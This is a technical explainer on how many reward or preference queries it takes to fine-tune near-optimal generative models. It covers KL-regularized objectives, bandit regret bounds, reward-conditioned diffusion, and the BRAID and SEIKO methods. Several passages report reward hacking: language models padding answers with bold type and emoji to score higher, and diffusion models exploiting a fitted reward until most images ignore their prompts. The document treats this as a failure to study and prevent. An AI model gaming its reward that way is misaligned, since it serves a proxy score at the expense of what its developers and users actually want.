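# How Many Reward or Preference Queries It Takes to Train a Near-Optimal Generative Model

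## What is counted, and what a regret guarantee promises

A generative model is a computer program that produces new outputs at random, such as images, protein sequences, molecules or passages of text. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over all possible outputs, and generating an output means drawing a sample from that distribution. A language model is a family of distributions over responses, one for each prompt. Developers first train a generative model on a large body of existing data, so that its samples resemble, for example, ordinary proteins or ordinary prose. But biologists seldom want an ordinary protein, so developers often add a second stage of training that shifts probability towards outputs that score well on a chosen quality, such as brightness in a fluorescent protein or helpfulness in an answer.

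The score is the reward, and each request for it is a query. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, note that the true reward in biology and chemistry comes from slow laboratory experiments, and that the aesthetic quality of an image depends on human judgement. Statistical theory can address how many queries it takes to train a model close to the best one attainable. Most of the answers borrow from the theory of bandits, which studies repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. "Best attainable" has a particular meaning when the model has to stay near its starting point. Most of the theorems bound regret, a running total of losses, and converting that bound into a number of queries takes a further step.

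### Scores, comparisons and what stays out of the count

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) divides queries into absolute ratings and preference comparisons. For a rating, a person or an instrument gives one output a number. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer project, for instance, annotators scored responses separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, while a mathematics answer can receive a 1 or a 0 because the right result is known. In the theory, the number is the true reward plus random noise. For a comparison, the annotator sees two outputs and picks the better one. This counts as one query because it produces one label, even though the model has to generate two samples. Many people find comparisons more natural to give, but the learner then observes only which output was preferred, not the reward of either.

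The Bradley-Terry model links contests to rewards. Write r(y) for the reward of output y. The model assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two outputs with equal reward each win half the time. An output whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95% of the time. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026), like much of this theory, restricts rewards to between 0 and 1, so the worst possible output still beats the best 27% of the time. A single label therefore carries little information, even from a careful annotator.

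Only differences in reward appear in the formula. If every reward rose by 5, the comparison probabilities would stay the same, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level of the reward. This does not harm training, as the next part explains. A more serious restriction is that Bradley-Terry preferences cannot form a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, although human preferences sometimes do. For such cases, Wang and colleagues also analyse a general preference model with no reward function, where the target is the equilibrium of a game between two copies of the generative model.

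The count also leaves out computing time. In the textbook-length *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) ask how many interactions a problem fundamentally requires and mostly leave aside the computation each one involves. Zhao and colleagues go further. They assume an oracle, a subroutine that returns the best model for any reward function, and don't count the computation it uses. In practice, developers can only approximate such an oracle, for example by rejection sampling.

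The query count also omits samples that nobody labels. A learner can fit a model of the reward to the labels it has, then generate and score millions of outputs against that model without making another query. Uehara and colleagues build their method on this separation, updating a diffusion model (a generator that turns random noise into an output step by step) against the fitted reward and making new queries only between updates. A method can therefore use very few queries but a lot of electricity. The query count is the right quantity to minimise when a label takes a week of lab work or an afternoon of a specialist's time, but probably not when a program can check an answer for almost nothing.

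### The regularized value and its optimum

If reward were the only goal, the best model would produce the single highest-scoring output every time. Few people want this, because it eliminates variety and because a reward fitted to limited feedback is unreliable far from the outputs that received labels. Zhao and colleagues mention language models that filled their answers with bold type and emoji to score higher on a learned reward. The usual remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from the reference model, the pretrained model from which training starts.

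Let p be the trained model and p₀ the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(p‖p₀) = average over samples y from p of log(p(y)/p₀(y))

is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they part. If p produces even one output that p₀ never produces, it is infinite. The regularized value of p is then

J(p) = (expected reward under p) − β · KL(p‖p₀),

where the penalty weight β, a positive number, sets the price of departure. With prompts, one averages this quantity over prompts as well.

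The best model under this objective has an explicit formula, and the derivation takes a few lines. Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(p) = −β · average over p of log[ p(y) / (p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The expression under the fraction bar is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. It is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to 1. Let Z be its sum over all outputs, and define

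p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

This does add up to 1. Substituting it back gives

J(p) = β · log Z − β · KL(p‖p*).

A KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when its two arguments agree. So p* is the unique optimum and its value is β log Z, as Wang and colleagues also state. The same line yields the shortfall of any other model:

J(p*) − J(p) = β · KL(p‖p*).

*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) gives this as an exact identity for every p with a finite penalty. Its β is the reciprocal of the one here. Learning to score well under the penalty is therefore the same task as learning to imitate p*, measured in different units.

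The formula also resolves the earlier worry about comparisons, because the optimum p* depends only on differences in reward, which comparisons reveal. Adding 5 to every reward multiplies the numerator of p* and the sum Z by the same factor, which cancels.

Suppose there are only two possible outputs, a dull one with reward 0 and a good one with reward 1. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and β = 0.25. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1 · e⁴ ≈ 5.46, so Z ≈ 6.36 and the optimum produces the good output 86% of the time. Its value is 0.25 · log 6.36 ≈ 0.46. The reference model has value 0.10, which is 0.36 below the optimum. A model that always produces the good output has an expected reward of 1, but a penalty of 0.25 · log 10 ≈ 0.58 reduces its value to 0.42. This is 0.04 below the optimum, even though its expected reward is higher. At β = 1, the penalty for departing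 from the reference model is weighted four times as heavily, and the optimum produces the good output only 23% of the time.

"Near-optimal" in these theorems therefore means near p*, which need not be near the best output. The difference can be large when good outputs are rare. Suppose one sample in a million from the reference model has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. With β = 0.05, the optimum produces the rare output 99.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so only about 2% of the time, because the penalty for always producing that output (0.1 · log 1,000,000 ≈ 1.4) exceeds its reward of 1. A learner could reach this second optimum exactly, with few queries, and still rarely produce the good output, so any query count needs to be read together with its β. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a similar caution about their own results in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed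 Bandits*: when the penalty is strong, an algorithm that does very well on the regularized objective may not do well on plain reward.

### The bandit yardsticks

In the classical bandit problem, a learner has K options, or arms, each with an unknown average payoff. In every round it picks one and sees a noisy payoff from that arm only. Regret is the sum, over all T rounds, of the gap between the best arm's average payoff and that of the arm picked. For generative models, the regularized value J replaces the average payoff, so regret is the sum of J(p*) − J(p_t), where p_t is the model used in round t. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to T, so regret that grows more slowly than T is a sign of learning.

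Always picking the arm with the best average so far can fail badly. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two arms. One always gives a reward of ½, and the other gives 1 with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise. If the learner tries each arm once, there is a ¼ chance that the better arm gives 0 and the learner never returns to it. The standard fix, called optimism, is to add to each arm's average a bonus that shrinks as the arm is tried more, then pick the arm with the highest total. The learner may then pick an arm because its average is high or because it has been tried only a few times. This algorithm, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), has regret of order √(KT) up to a logarithmic factor. Later refinements removed the factor, and no algorithm can do better than order √(KT) on every problem.

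The √(KT) rate follows from a rough calculation. If T trials are spread evenly over K arms, each arm gets T/K trials, enough to estimate its average reward to within about √(K/T). If one arm is better than the others by only that much, the learner cannot reliably identify it, so it loses about √(K/T) in each of T rounds, or about √(KT) in total. This is a worst-case figure, with the gap between arms chosen to make regret as large as possible for the given T. On a fixed problem, where the gaps do not change as T grows, UCB's regret grows only like log T, but the factor multiplying log T becomes enormous when the gaps are small.

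The √(KT) bound is useless for a generative model because K is the number of possible outputs, which can be enormous. The fluorescent proteins in the experiments of Uehara and colleagues are sequences of 237 amino acids, and with twenty kinds of amino acid there are about 10³⁰⁸ such sequences. A useful bound requires an assumption that lets the learner infer the reward of some outputs from the reward of others. The simplest such assumption is a linear reward, meaning that each output has d known numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Foster and Rakhlin show that LinUCB, an optimistic algorithm for this case, has regret of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of outputs. SEIKO, the algorithm of Uehara and colleagues, has a guarantee of the same order for linear rewards with the KL penalty included.

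Dividing these rates by T, as the next part explains, shows that training a final model within ε of the best takes about K/ε² queries for K arms and d²/ε² for linear rewards with d features. With a hundred features and ε = 0.1, that is a million queries, ignoring constants. Halving the error takes four times as many queries. Later results, including logarithmic regret, count as improvements over this 1/ε² rate.

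In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms per round and finds out only which one won. Zhao and colleagues trace the theory of learning from human preferences back to this problem. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case rate is the same as for scores. The learner can keep one arm as a fixed opponent and use an ordinary K-armed algorithm to maximise the chance of beating it, with regret of order √(KT) measured in chances of winning. Since the slope of σ between −1 and 1 never drops below 0.197, a loss in the chance of winning translates into a loss of reward at most about five times as large. This argument counts regret for only one arm of each pair, as Wang and colleagues do when they define regret for comparisons. If both arms count, because real users have to put up with both, a mediocre fixed opponent adds regret in every round, so the algorithm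 has to improve the opponent too. The factor of five depends heavily on the range of the rewards. If they can differ by 5 instead of 1, it becomes about 150, because the better of two very unequal outputs nearly always wins and the result provides little information. For linear rewards, Ji and colleagues list an existing bound of order d²/ε² comparisons, the same order as for scores.

### From regret to a number of queries

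Suppose a theorem guarantees that an algorithm's regret after T queries, one per round, is at most R(T). The algorithm has then produced T models, p₁ to p_T, and by the definition of regret their average shortfall is at most R(T)/T. This guarantee applies to the average over all T models, but a developer needs a single model.

The mixture of the list will do. To produce an output, choose one of the T models uniformly at random and draw a sample from it. The expected reward of this mixture is exactly the average of the T expected rewards. Its penalty is at most the average of the T penalties, because the KL divergence is convex: mixing distributions can bring them closer to the reference model on average but never further away. Take two models that each always produce a different one of two outputs, with a reference model that is a fair coin. Each has a divergence of log 2 from the reference.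 Their mixture is a fair coin too, and has none. Reward minus penalty is therefore a concave function of the model, and

J(mixture) ≥ [J(p₁) + … + J(p_T)] / T ≥ J(p*) − R(T)/T.

Foster and Rakhlin use the same step, an application of Jensen's inequality, to turn a sequence of predictors into a single one. The only remaining step is to calculate the smallest T for which R(T)/T is at most ε.

Suppose the target is an average shortfall of ε = 0.1. If the regret is 10√T, the average shortfall is 10/√T, which falls to 0.1 at 10,000 queries. If the regret is 10 log T (natural logarithm), the average shortfall is (10 log T)/T, which falls to 0.1 at about 650 queries. The gap between the two query counts grows as ε gets smaller.

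| Regret after T queries | Queries for ε = 0.1 | Queries for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10√T | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 log T | about 650 | about 9,100 |

Making the target ten times tighter requires a hundred times as many queries under square-root regret and about fourteen times as many under logarithmic regret. Using the same constant of 10 in both rows somewhat favors logarithmic regret. In the bounds of Ji and colleagues, the factor in front of the logarithm is proportional to 1/β, so with a weak penalty it can be large enough to cancel the advantage at any realistic number of queries.

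The guarantee does not cover the last model, p_T, because regret is a sum over all T models and one bad model may add little to it. An algorithm could produce 9,999 perfect models and then a final one with a shortfall of 1. Its total regret would be 1 and its average shortfall 0.0001, even though the last model is bad. This need not happen in practice, but ruling it out takes a separate proof about the final model. A developer who does not want to store T models can pick one of them at random and keep it. Its expected shortfall is at most ε, so by Markov's inequality it is within 2ε of the best with probability at least one half. This is a weaker guarantee than the one for the mixture, and checking whether the chosen model is that good would take more queries.

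The conversion can also overstate the number of queries needed, because regret includes the loss from every poor output tried during learning, while a query count depends only on the quality of the final model. A simple method for K arms is to try all of them equally often for a while, then commit to the one with the best average. Foster and Rakhlin put its regret at order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), clearly worse than UCB's, and the conversion turns this into K/ε³ queries. But after N trials each arm's average is accurate to about √(K/N), so the committed arm is within ε of the best once N is about K/ε², up to logarithms, which is as good as UCB. The regret bound doesn't show this because the final model is much better than the average one.

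A proof that every algorithm must suffer large regret does not show that every algorithm needs many queries, because an algorithm that is allowed to produce poor outputs while learning may finish with fewer queries. Ji and colleagues point this out about their own lower bound on regret, and they use its proof to derive a separate lower bound on queries.

### What the bounds assume about the reward and the data

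Four more terms appear in nearly every theorem on the subject, and a small example can explain them. Suppose a chemist describes each molecule by two features, size and polarity, both scaled between 0 and 1, and a learner fits rewards of the form (weight 1) × size + (weight 2) × polarity.

**Realizability** is the assumption that the true reward function is among those the learner can represent. Here it means that some pair of weights gives the right expected reward for every molecule. If the chemist's property peaks at medium size, no such pair exists, and more queries will not help. The learner settles on the best-fitting slope and keeps recommending molecules that are too large or too small. Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both assume realizability, as does most of this literature. The assumption is more plausible for a large neural network than for a weighted sum of two features,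 but richer classes of functions make the remaining quantities larger.

The **covering number** measures how rich the class is. It is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within a chosen distance ε of one of them at every output. For linear rewards with d features, when the weight and feature vectors have length at most 1, Foster and Rakhlin bound it by (1 + 2/ε)^d. At ε = 0.1, the bound is 21² = 441 for two features and about 3 × 10²⁶ for twenty. Query counts involve only the logarithm, which is about 6 for two features and 61 for twenty. This logarithm is proportional to d, apart from a factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks.

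**Coverage** describes how well the model that collects the data samples the outputs that matter. Zhao and colleagues give a strict version. For two candidate reward functions and one output, they divide the squared disagreement on that output by the average squared disagreement on samples from the reference model. The coverage coefficient is the largest possible value of this ratio over all outputs and all pairs of candidates. For a linear example, suppose the two features now indicate two families of molecule, A and B, each with its own unknown reward. If the reference model produces A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, two candidates that differ only about B disagree on one sample in a hundred, and the coefficient is 100. If the model produces both equally often, the coefficient is 2, the number of features. In general, a well-chosen sampling distribution reduces the coefficient to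 order d for linear rewards. If the model never produces B, the coefficient is infinite, and no number of samples from that model will reveal B's reward. Less demanding versions consider only the outputs the best model relies on, so uncertainty about the rewards of clearly poor molecules does no harm.

When the learner chooses its queries as it goes, there is no fixed sampling distribution, so many theorems use the **eluder dimension** instead. Informally, it is the largest number of times a new output can be a surprise, meaning that some function in the class fits all the earlier outputs well but is wrong about the new one. In the size and polarity example with exact scores, the rewards of molecules with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) determine both weights, so no later output can be a surprise and the eluder dimension is 2. When small errors are allowed, Foster and Rakhlin put it at order d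 · log(1/ε) for linear rewards.

Other classes can have much larger eluder dimensions. Suppose exactly one of A outputs has reward 1, the rest have reward ½, and the learner does not know which is which. There are only A candidate functions, so the logarithm of their number is small. But querying an output with reward ½ rules out only one candidate, so surprises can occur A − 1 times, and any algorithm needs on the order of A queries to find the best output. Even a single ReLU neuron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, can have an eluder dimension exponential in d.

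The general bound for optimistic algorithms is that regret is at most of order √(eluder dimension × T × logarithm of the class size), with the covering number replacing the class size when the class is infinite. This bound applies to many problems but is often loose. For K unrelated arms, the eluder dimension and the logarithm of the covering number are each about K, so the bound is of order K√T, while the correct order is √(KT). With 100 arms, the bound overstates the regret by a factor of 10 and the number of queries by a factor of 100. Ji and colleagues found the same extra factor of K when they applied an earlier general bound for the regularized objective to the K-armed case.

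## Training a diffusion model from a fixed set of scored samples

A diffusion model generates an output by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. To train one, developers add known amounts of noise to real examples. In a common scheme, the noisy version of an example y at time t is e^(−t/2) · y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 − e^(−t). At t = 0 this is y itself, and by t = 10 the formula shrinks y to less than 1% of its original size. A neural network learns to predict the clean example from the noisy version and the time. Its prediction gives the direction in which a noisy sample should move to look more like real data. (Statisticians call this direction the "score", which is unrelated to the scores that queries return.) To generate an output, a program starts with pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the direction and moves the sample a little that way, often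 about fifty times.

The network can also take another input, such as a text prompt, that changes how it removes noise. If that input is a reward, a developer can train the network on outputs with known rewards, then input a high reward to generate new outputs. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analyses this method for a fixed set of n scored samples, so n is the number of queries. In work on fixed data, "regret" usually means the final model's shortfall rather than a running total, so these bounds need no conversion.

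### Three sources of shortfall

Yuan and colleagues assume that there are n scored samples and a much larger number m of unscored ones. Each sample is a list of D numbers, but all samples lie in an unknown linear subspace with only d dimensions. For example, if D = 3 and d = 2, the samples all lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. The subspace represents the constraints that make an output realistic, such as those that keep a protein stable. Samples follow a Gaussian distribution within the subspace. The reward is linear there, and a penalty lowers it for outputs outside the subspace.

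The algorithm first fits a linear reward function to the scored samples by ridge regression, which is least squares with a mild penalty on large coefficients. It uses the fitted function to label every unscored sample with an estimated reward, then trains a diffusion model on these samples with the label as an extra input. To generate samples, the developer sets that input to a target reward a. The estimated labels require no further queries, but they add no information about the reward, and they contain any error in the fitted function.

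The theorem bounds the gap between the target and what the model delivers:

a − (average true reward of the generated outputs) ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₃.

Here a model is compared with a target that the user picks, with no KL penalty, whereas under the regularized value it is compared with the best attainable model.

E₁ is the error of the fitted reward on outputs that match the target. It is of order

√V(a) · √(d · log n / n),

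where V(a) measures how far those outputs extend in directions that the scored samples cover poorly. This is the term that matches bandit theory. Consider a learner who receives a log of arms and payoffs that somebody else chose, and who must commit to a way of picking arms without trying any. If the payoff is linear and the learner fits it by the same regression, its shortfall has a bound of the same form. The outputs are the arms, and the generative model is the rule for picking them. Ignoring logarithms, keeping E₁ below ε takes about V(a) · d/ε² scores.

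The subspace dimension d appears in E₁ in place of the full dimension D because all the scored samples lie in the subspace, so ridge regression fits weights only along its d directions. The outputs that match the target lie there too, so what the regression fails to learn about the other D − d directions doesn't affect their predicted reward. Yuan and colleagues credit the diffusion model with learning the subspace, but the explanation above is simpler for this term. With d = 16 and D = 64, replacing D² by d² reduces the count by a factor of 16.

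E₂ is the diffusion model's own error within the subspace. The model trained mostly on ordinary samples and now has to produce unusual ones, and E₂ grows with this distribution shift. It is of order

S(a) · a · ((d²D + D²d)/m)^(1/6),

where S(a) measures the shift. In a special case that Yuan and colleagues work out, S(a) is of the order of the larger of a and d, so E₂ grows in proportion to a up to about a = d and in proportion to a² beyond. Only unscored samples reduce this term, and they do so slowly, since halving it takes 64 times as many. With d = 16, D = 64 and all hidden constants set to 1, bringing E₂ down to a tenth of the target would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Real training does far better than that, so the formula is useful for how the error depends on a and not as a sample size.

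E₃ is the average penalty for leaving the subspace. The diffusion model has to estimate the subspace from unscored data, and a slight error in the subspace's estimated tilt matters more the further an output lies from the centre. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) conclude in the journal version, *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*, that a developer who wants realistic outputs has to avoid setting the target too high.

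### Why a higher target needs more scores

Suppose each molecule has one feature, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among the scored samples. The true reward equals the feature, and each score carries noise of standard deviation 0.5. After n scores, the fitted slope is off by about 0.5/√n. To reach a target reward of a, the generator has to produce molecules whose feature is near a, where the slope error causes a reward error of about 0.5a/√n. Keeping the reward error to 0.1 takes 25 scores for a target of 1, 100 for a target of 2 and 900 for a target of 6. If the allowed error is instead 10% of the target, 25 scores are enough in every case, provided the reward is still linear in the feature at the target.

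With d features, the same effect appears in V(a). If a is the target reward in standard deviations above the average, V(a) is at most of order a² + d, so the number of scores needed is about d(a² + d)/ε². For d = 16 and ε = 0.1, again ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 27,000 scores for a = 1, 51,000 for a = 4 and 435,000 for a = 16. The number is nearly flat until a approaches √d and then grows with a².

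Yuan and colleagues checked the pattern in a simulation with d = 16 and D = 64. At low targets, the average reward of the generated samples rose almost in proportion to the target. At higher targets it fell, because the samples left the subspace and the distribution shift grew quickly. They also steered Stable Diffusion v1.5, a public image generator, with a reward model fitted to scored images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The "true" reward was an image classifier with a random final layer, which happened to favour colourful natural scenes. They tried five targets from 1 to 16 at five steering strengths, with 100 images for each combination. Higher targets raised the predicted reward but widened the gap between predicted and true reward. The images also became more vivid, but their quality declined.

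Li and colleagues show that E₁ keeps the same order when Bradley-Terry preferences replace scores. Without the assumption that the reward is linear, training takes many more scores. For a general reward of smoothness k (roughly, the number of well-behaved derivatives), the estimation error falls only as n^(−k/(2k+d)). With d = 16 and k = 2 the exponent is −1/10, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as many scores. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) trains directly on the scored data, without a fitted reward or estimated labels, but its bound still contains a factor for distribution shift.

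### Pessimism

Conditioning on a target reward works best when the data include outputs with rewards near it. The alternative is to fit a reward model and train the diffusion model to maximise its estimates. Among millions of candidate outputs, some poorly measured ones will have estimates that are too high by chance, and maximising the estimate selects those outputs. Kim, Gu and Yuan (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, call this objective hacking, or reward hacking. When new queries are possible, as in SEIKO, the next round of scores exposes these errors, but a fixed dataset provides no such check.

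The usual protection is pessimism, which means choosing the option with the highest lower bound on its average reward. Suppose a log contains 100 trials of arm A, with average reward 0.7 and uncertainty 0.1, and four trials of arm B, with average reward 0.9 and uncertainty 0.5. An optimistic learner picks B, because its true average could be as high as 1.4, and learns from the result. A learner that cannot collect more data should compare the lower bounds, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and pick A. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the resulting guarantee depends only on how much the learner underestimates the best option. Uncertainty about bad arms does no harm, because subtracting it only makes them look worse.

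The group behind SEIKO applied this idea to diffusion models in a method named BRAID, which Uehara, Zhao and colleagues present in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024). BRAID starts from a reference model p₀ and a fixed set of scored outputs, which may come from a different distribution. It fits a reward estimate r̂ and an uncertainty ĝ, and the theory assumes that with high probability r̂(y) is within ĝ(y) of the true reward for every valid output y. Training then maximises

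(average of r̂ − ĝ under p) − β · KL(p‖p₀).

This objective is the regularized value with the pessimistic reward r̂ − ĝ in place of the true reward r, so making the same substitution in the formula for p* gives its optimum, p̂. In practice, the program generates a batch of outputs, computes the objective from the fitted functions, and adjusts the network's weights to increase it, without making any queries.

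The KL penalty keeps the model close to outputs that are likely under the reference model, but a likely protein may still belong to a family that nobody has scored. The uncertainty penalty discourages such proteins but doesn't measure whether a protein is valid, so Uehara and colleagues keep both. The need for both may depend on the application. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports high-quality results for language models trained on a pessimistic reward with no KL penalty.

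### What BRAID guarantees

Let q be any model to compare with, and let J be the regularized value under the true reward. The guarantee is

J(q) − J(p̂) ≤ 2 · (average of ĝ under q) ≤ 2 · √C(q) · √(average of ĝ² over the scored data),

where C(q) is the largest ratio between the probability that q gives an output and the probability that the scored data give it.

To prove the first inequality, write Ĵ for the value under the pessimistic reward. BRAID's model p̂ maximises Ĵ, so Ĵ(p̂) is at least Ĵ(q). The pessimistic reward never exceeds the true one, so J(p̂) is at least Ĵ(p̂). The shortfall J(q) − J(p̂) is therefore at most J(q) − Ĵ(q). The KL terms cancel, leaving the average of r − r̂ + ĝ under q, which is at most twice the average of ĝ under q. Setting q to the optimum p* bounds the shortfall from the best attainable model.

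C(q) is a coverage coefficient. If it is 100, the bound is ten times larger than with full coverage, and it takes a hundred times as many scores to bring it back down. If q relies on outputs that the scored data never include, C(q) is infinite, but the scores can still be informative if those outputs share features with the scored ones. Suppose the reward is proportional to size, the scored molecules have sizes spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and q produces only molecules of size 1. None of the scored molecules is that large, but their scores can still be used to estimate how fast the reward grows with size. A refined coefficient C̄ compares average squared features instead of probabilities, and here it equals 1/(0.25/3) = 12.

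With this coefficient, Uehara and colleagues show that the shortfall is at most of order √(C̄ · d̄³/n), where d̄ is roughly the number of features that matter at the given sample size. Reducing the shortfall to ε therefore takes about C̄ · d̄³/ε² scores, or 10⁸ · C̄ for a hundred features and ε = 0.1. By the same rough estimate, it takes about 10⁶ scores with LinUCB, an optimistic bandit algorithm that chooses its own queries, though without the KL penalty.

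Some of that difference may come from the method and its analysis. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) proves that a common form of pessimism can have a shortfall √d times larger than necessary, so it can need d times as many scores to reach the same shortfall. The dependence on coverage looks harder to avoid. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren, 2026) studies sequences of decisions scored only once, at the end, and proves matching upper and lower bounds proportional to √(coverage/n). A KL penalty can improve the dependence on n to order 1/n, as *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) discusses, but BRAID's analysis does not use this.

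### How BRAID performed

The experiments compared two versions of BRAID. One computes ĝ from how much each output resembles the scored ones. The other fits three or four reward models to resampled data and uses their lowest prediction as ĝ. The second is convenient for neural networks, but even the lowest prediction can be too high, so the theorem's assumption about ĝ may not hold.

Two of the three tasks used public datasets of measured sequences. One contains about 700,000 DNA enhancers (stretches that regulate gene activity), and the other contains about 300,000 RNA segments that affect protein production. Uehara and colleagues used part of each dataset to train a neural network that served as the true reward. From the rest, they removed the top 5% of enhancers and the top 40% of RNA segments, so that a method had to generate sequences better than its training data to do well. Both versions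 of BRAID scored higher than the same training without pessimism, which scored higher than two methods that condition on a high target reward.

For images, the scored set had 255,490 pictures with ratings from an automatic aesthetic predictor. That predictor gives high ratings even to pictures that ignore the prompt, so a second model checked whether the requested animal was present and set the score to 0 if not. Without pessimism, training went as follows:

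| Stage of training without pessimism | Average score | Images that failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.79 | 0 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 6.23 | 0 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 6.87 | 0 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 6.48 | 50 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 0.20 | 389 of 400 |

The 11 images that passed at the last checkpoint still averaged about 7.3, so the collapse came entirely from images that didn't match their prompts. This baseline collapsed even though it had the same KL penalty weight as BRAID, which supports the argument that a KL penalty alone is not enough. In the paper's four side-by-side pairs of animal pictures, BRAID's scores range from 7.33 to 7.92 and the baseline's from 6.65 to 7.43. Printed examples are weak evidence, but these agree with the paper's plots of the full score distributions.

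These tests still used some queries. In the sequence tasks, each method could use 2,400 evaluations of the true reward to decide when to stop training and, in one version of BRAID, how strong to make the pessimism. For the images, the team also used the true evaluation to choose each method's best checkpoint. This choice matters a lot, since the table shows that stopping two checkpoints later turns a good model into a useless one. The comparisons support the use of pessimism, but they don't test the predicted 1/√n rate because they keep the size of the scored set fixed.

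### Outputs unlike the scored ones

In the earlier example of molecules with one feature and a target of 6, the formula gave a requirement of 900 scores. A set of 900 ordinary samples has about a 97% chance of containing no molecule whose feature exceeds 4. A second reward function could equal the feature up to 4 and then decline, so that a molecule at 6 earns 2. In nearly every such set, both functions would fit the scores equally well, and another thousand scores from the same range would not distinguish them. The guarantee at 6 comes from the assumption that the reward is a straight line. A single query at 6 would probably show which function is right.

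In higher dimensions the problem arises even when a learner can predict almost every output accurately. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) studies how to choose a limited number of sets that together cover as many items as possible. The number of items covered is easy to learn from samples, and easy to maximise approximately when the function is known. Yet no algorithm that sees only a polynomial number of scored samples can guarantee any constant fraction of the best value, whatever distribution the samples come from. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains this and similar results by showing that the best solutions depend on a hidden grouping of the variables that hardly affects typical samples, so a model can be accurate on almost all inputs but still wrong at the optimum.

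Qian and colleagues then prove that for several standard search methods, including gradient descent on convex functions, the learned model has to be accurate only at the points the search visits. This is a much weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere. But a successful search ends among the best outputs, so the scored data still have to be informative about those outputs.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, give an upper bound on the chance that a fitted model ranks a near-optimal design below a poor one. The bound grows with the average distance between near-optimal designs and the scored data. They regard this as an intrinsic limit, although a growing upper bound does not prove that the error must grow. In their test on the Branin function, a smooth two-variable surface with three peaks, a model trained to rank designs recovered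 all three peaks from the worst 60% of the designs, but a model trained to predict values did not. Extrapolation can therefore work when the model correctly continues the shape of the reward beyond the data. Generative models may extrapolate less. *The Offline-Frontier Shift* (2026) finds that they stay closer to the scored data than evolutionary search does, and that this matters more the further the best designs are from that data.

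Benchmark results for fixed data can look better than these limits suggest. In a task with DNA sequences of length 8, the best sequence in the scored set had a normalized score of 0.44, where 1 is the best known. Lyu and colleagues report 0.91 for GTG, a method based on a diffusion model, and 0.99 for their own. On a superconductor task with 86 variables, where the best score in the set was 0.40, the same two methods reached only 0.48 and 0.51. Each method's score is for the best of 128 proposals, and identifying that proposal takes 128 new queries.

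## Fine-tuning a diffusion model with new reward queries

A learner that can make new queries can test its guesses about unscored outputs, but it still has to decide which outputs to query. A laboratory, for example, may have time to test only a few thousand proteins, and most amino acid sequences a program could propose are not working proteins.

SEIKO, which Uehara and colleagues presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2024, uses the diffusion model to generate its queries. It starts with a pretrained model and no scores, then retrains the model as scores come in.

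### One round of SEIKO

In each round i, from 1 to T, SEIKO takes four steps:

1. Generate an output yᵢ from the current model pᵢ₋₁. In the first round this is the reference model p₀.
2. Query its score, which is the true reward r(yᵢ) plus noise.
3. Fit a reward estimate r̂ᵢ and an uncertainty ĝᵢ to all the scores so far.
4. Train the diffusion model on r̂ᵢ + ĝᵢ, with KL penalties and without any queries, to obtain pᵢ.

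SEIKO's theory, like BRAID's, assumes that the true reward of every valid output y is within ĝᵢ(y) of the estimate r̂ᵢ(y). SEIKO adds this uncertainty to the estimate instead of subtracting it as BRAID does, so the optimistic reward uᵢ = r̂ᵢ + ĝᵢ is never below the true reward.

When the reward is linear in a feature vector φ(y), SEIKO fits it by ridge regression and uses

ĝᵢ(y) = C · min(1, √(φ(y)ᵀ (Σᵢ + λI)⁻¹ φ(y))).

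Here Σᵢ is the sum of φφᵀ over the outputs queried so far, λ is the ridge penalty, and C depends on the noise and the desired confidence. The square root is small in directions that the queries have covered well. If the outputs fall into separate families, each with its own unknown reward, the square root reduces to 1/√(n + λ) for a family with n queries.

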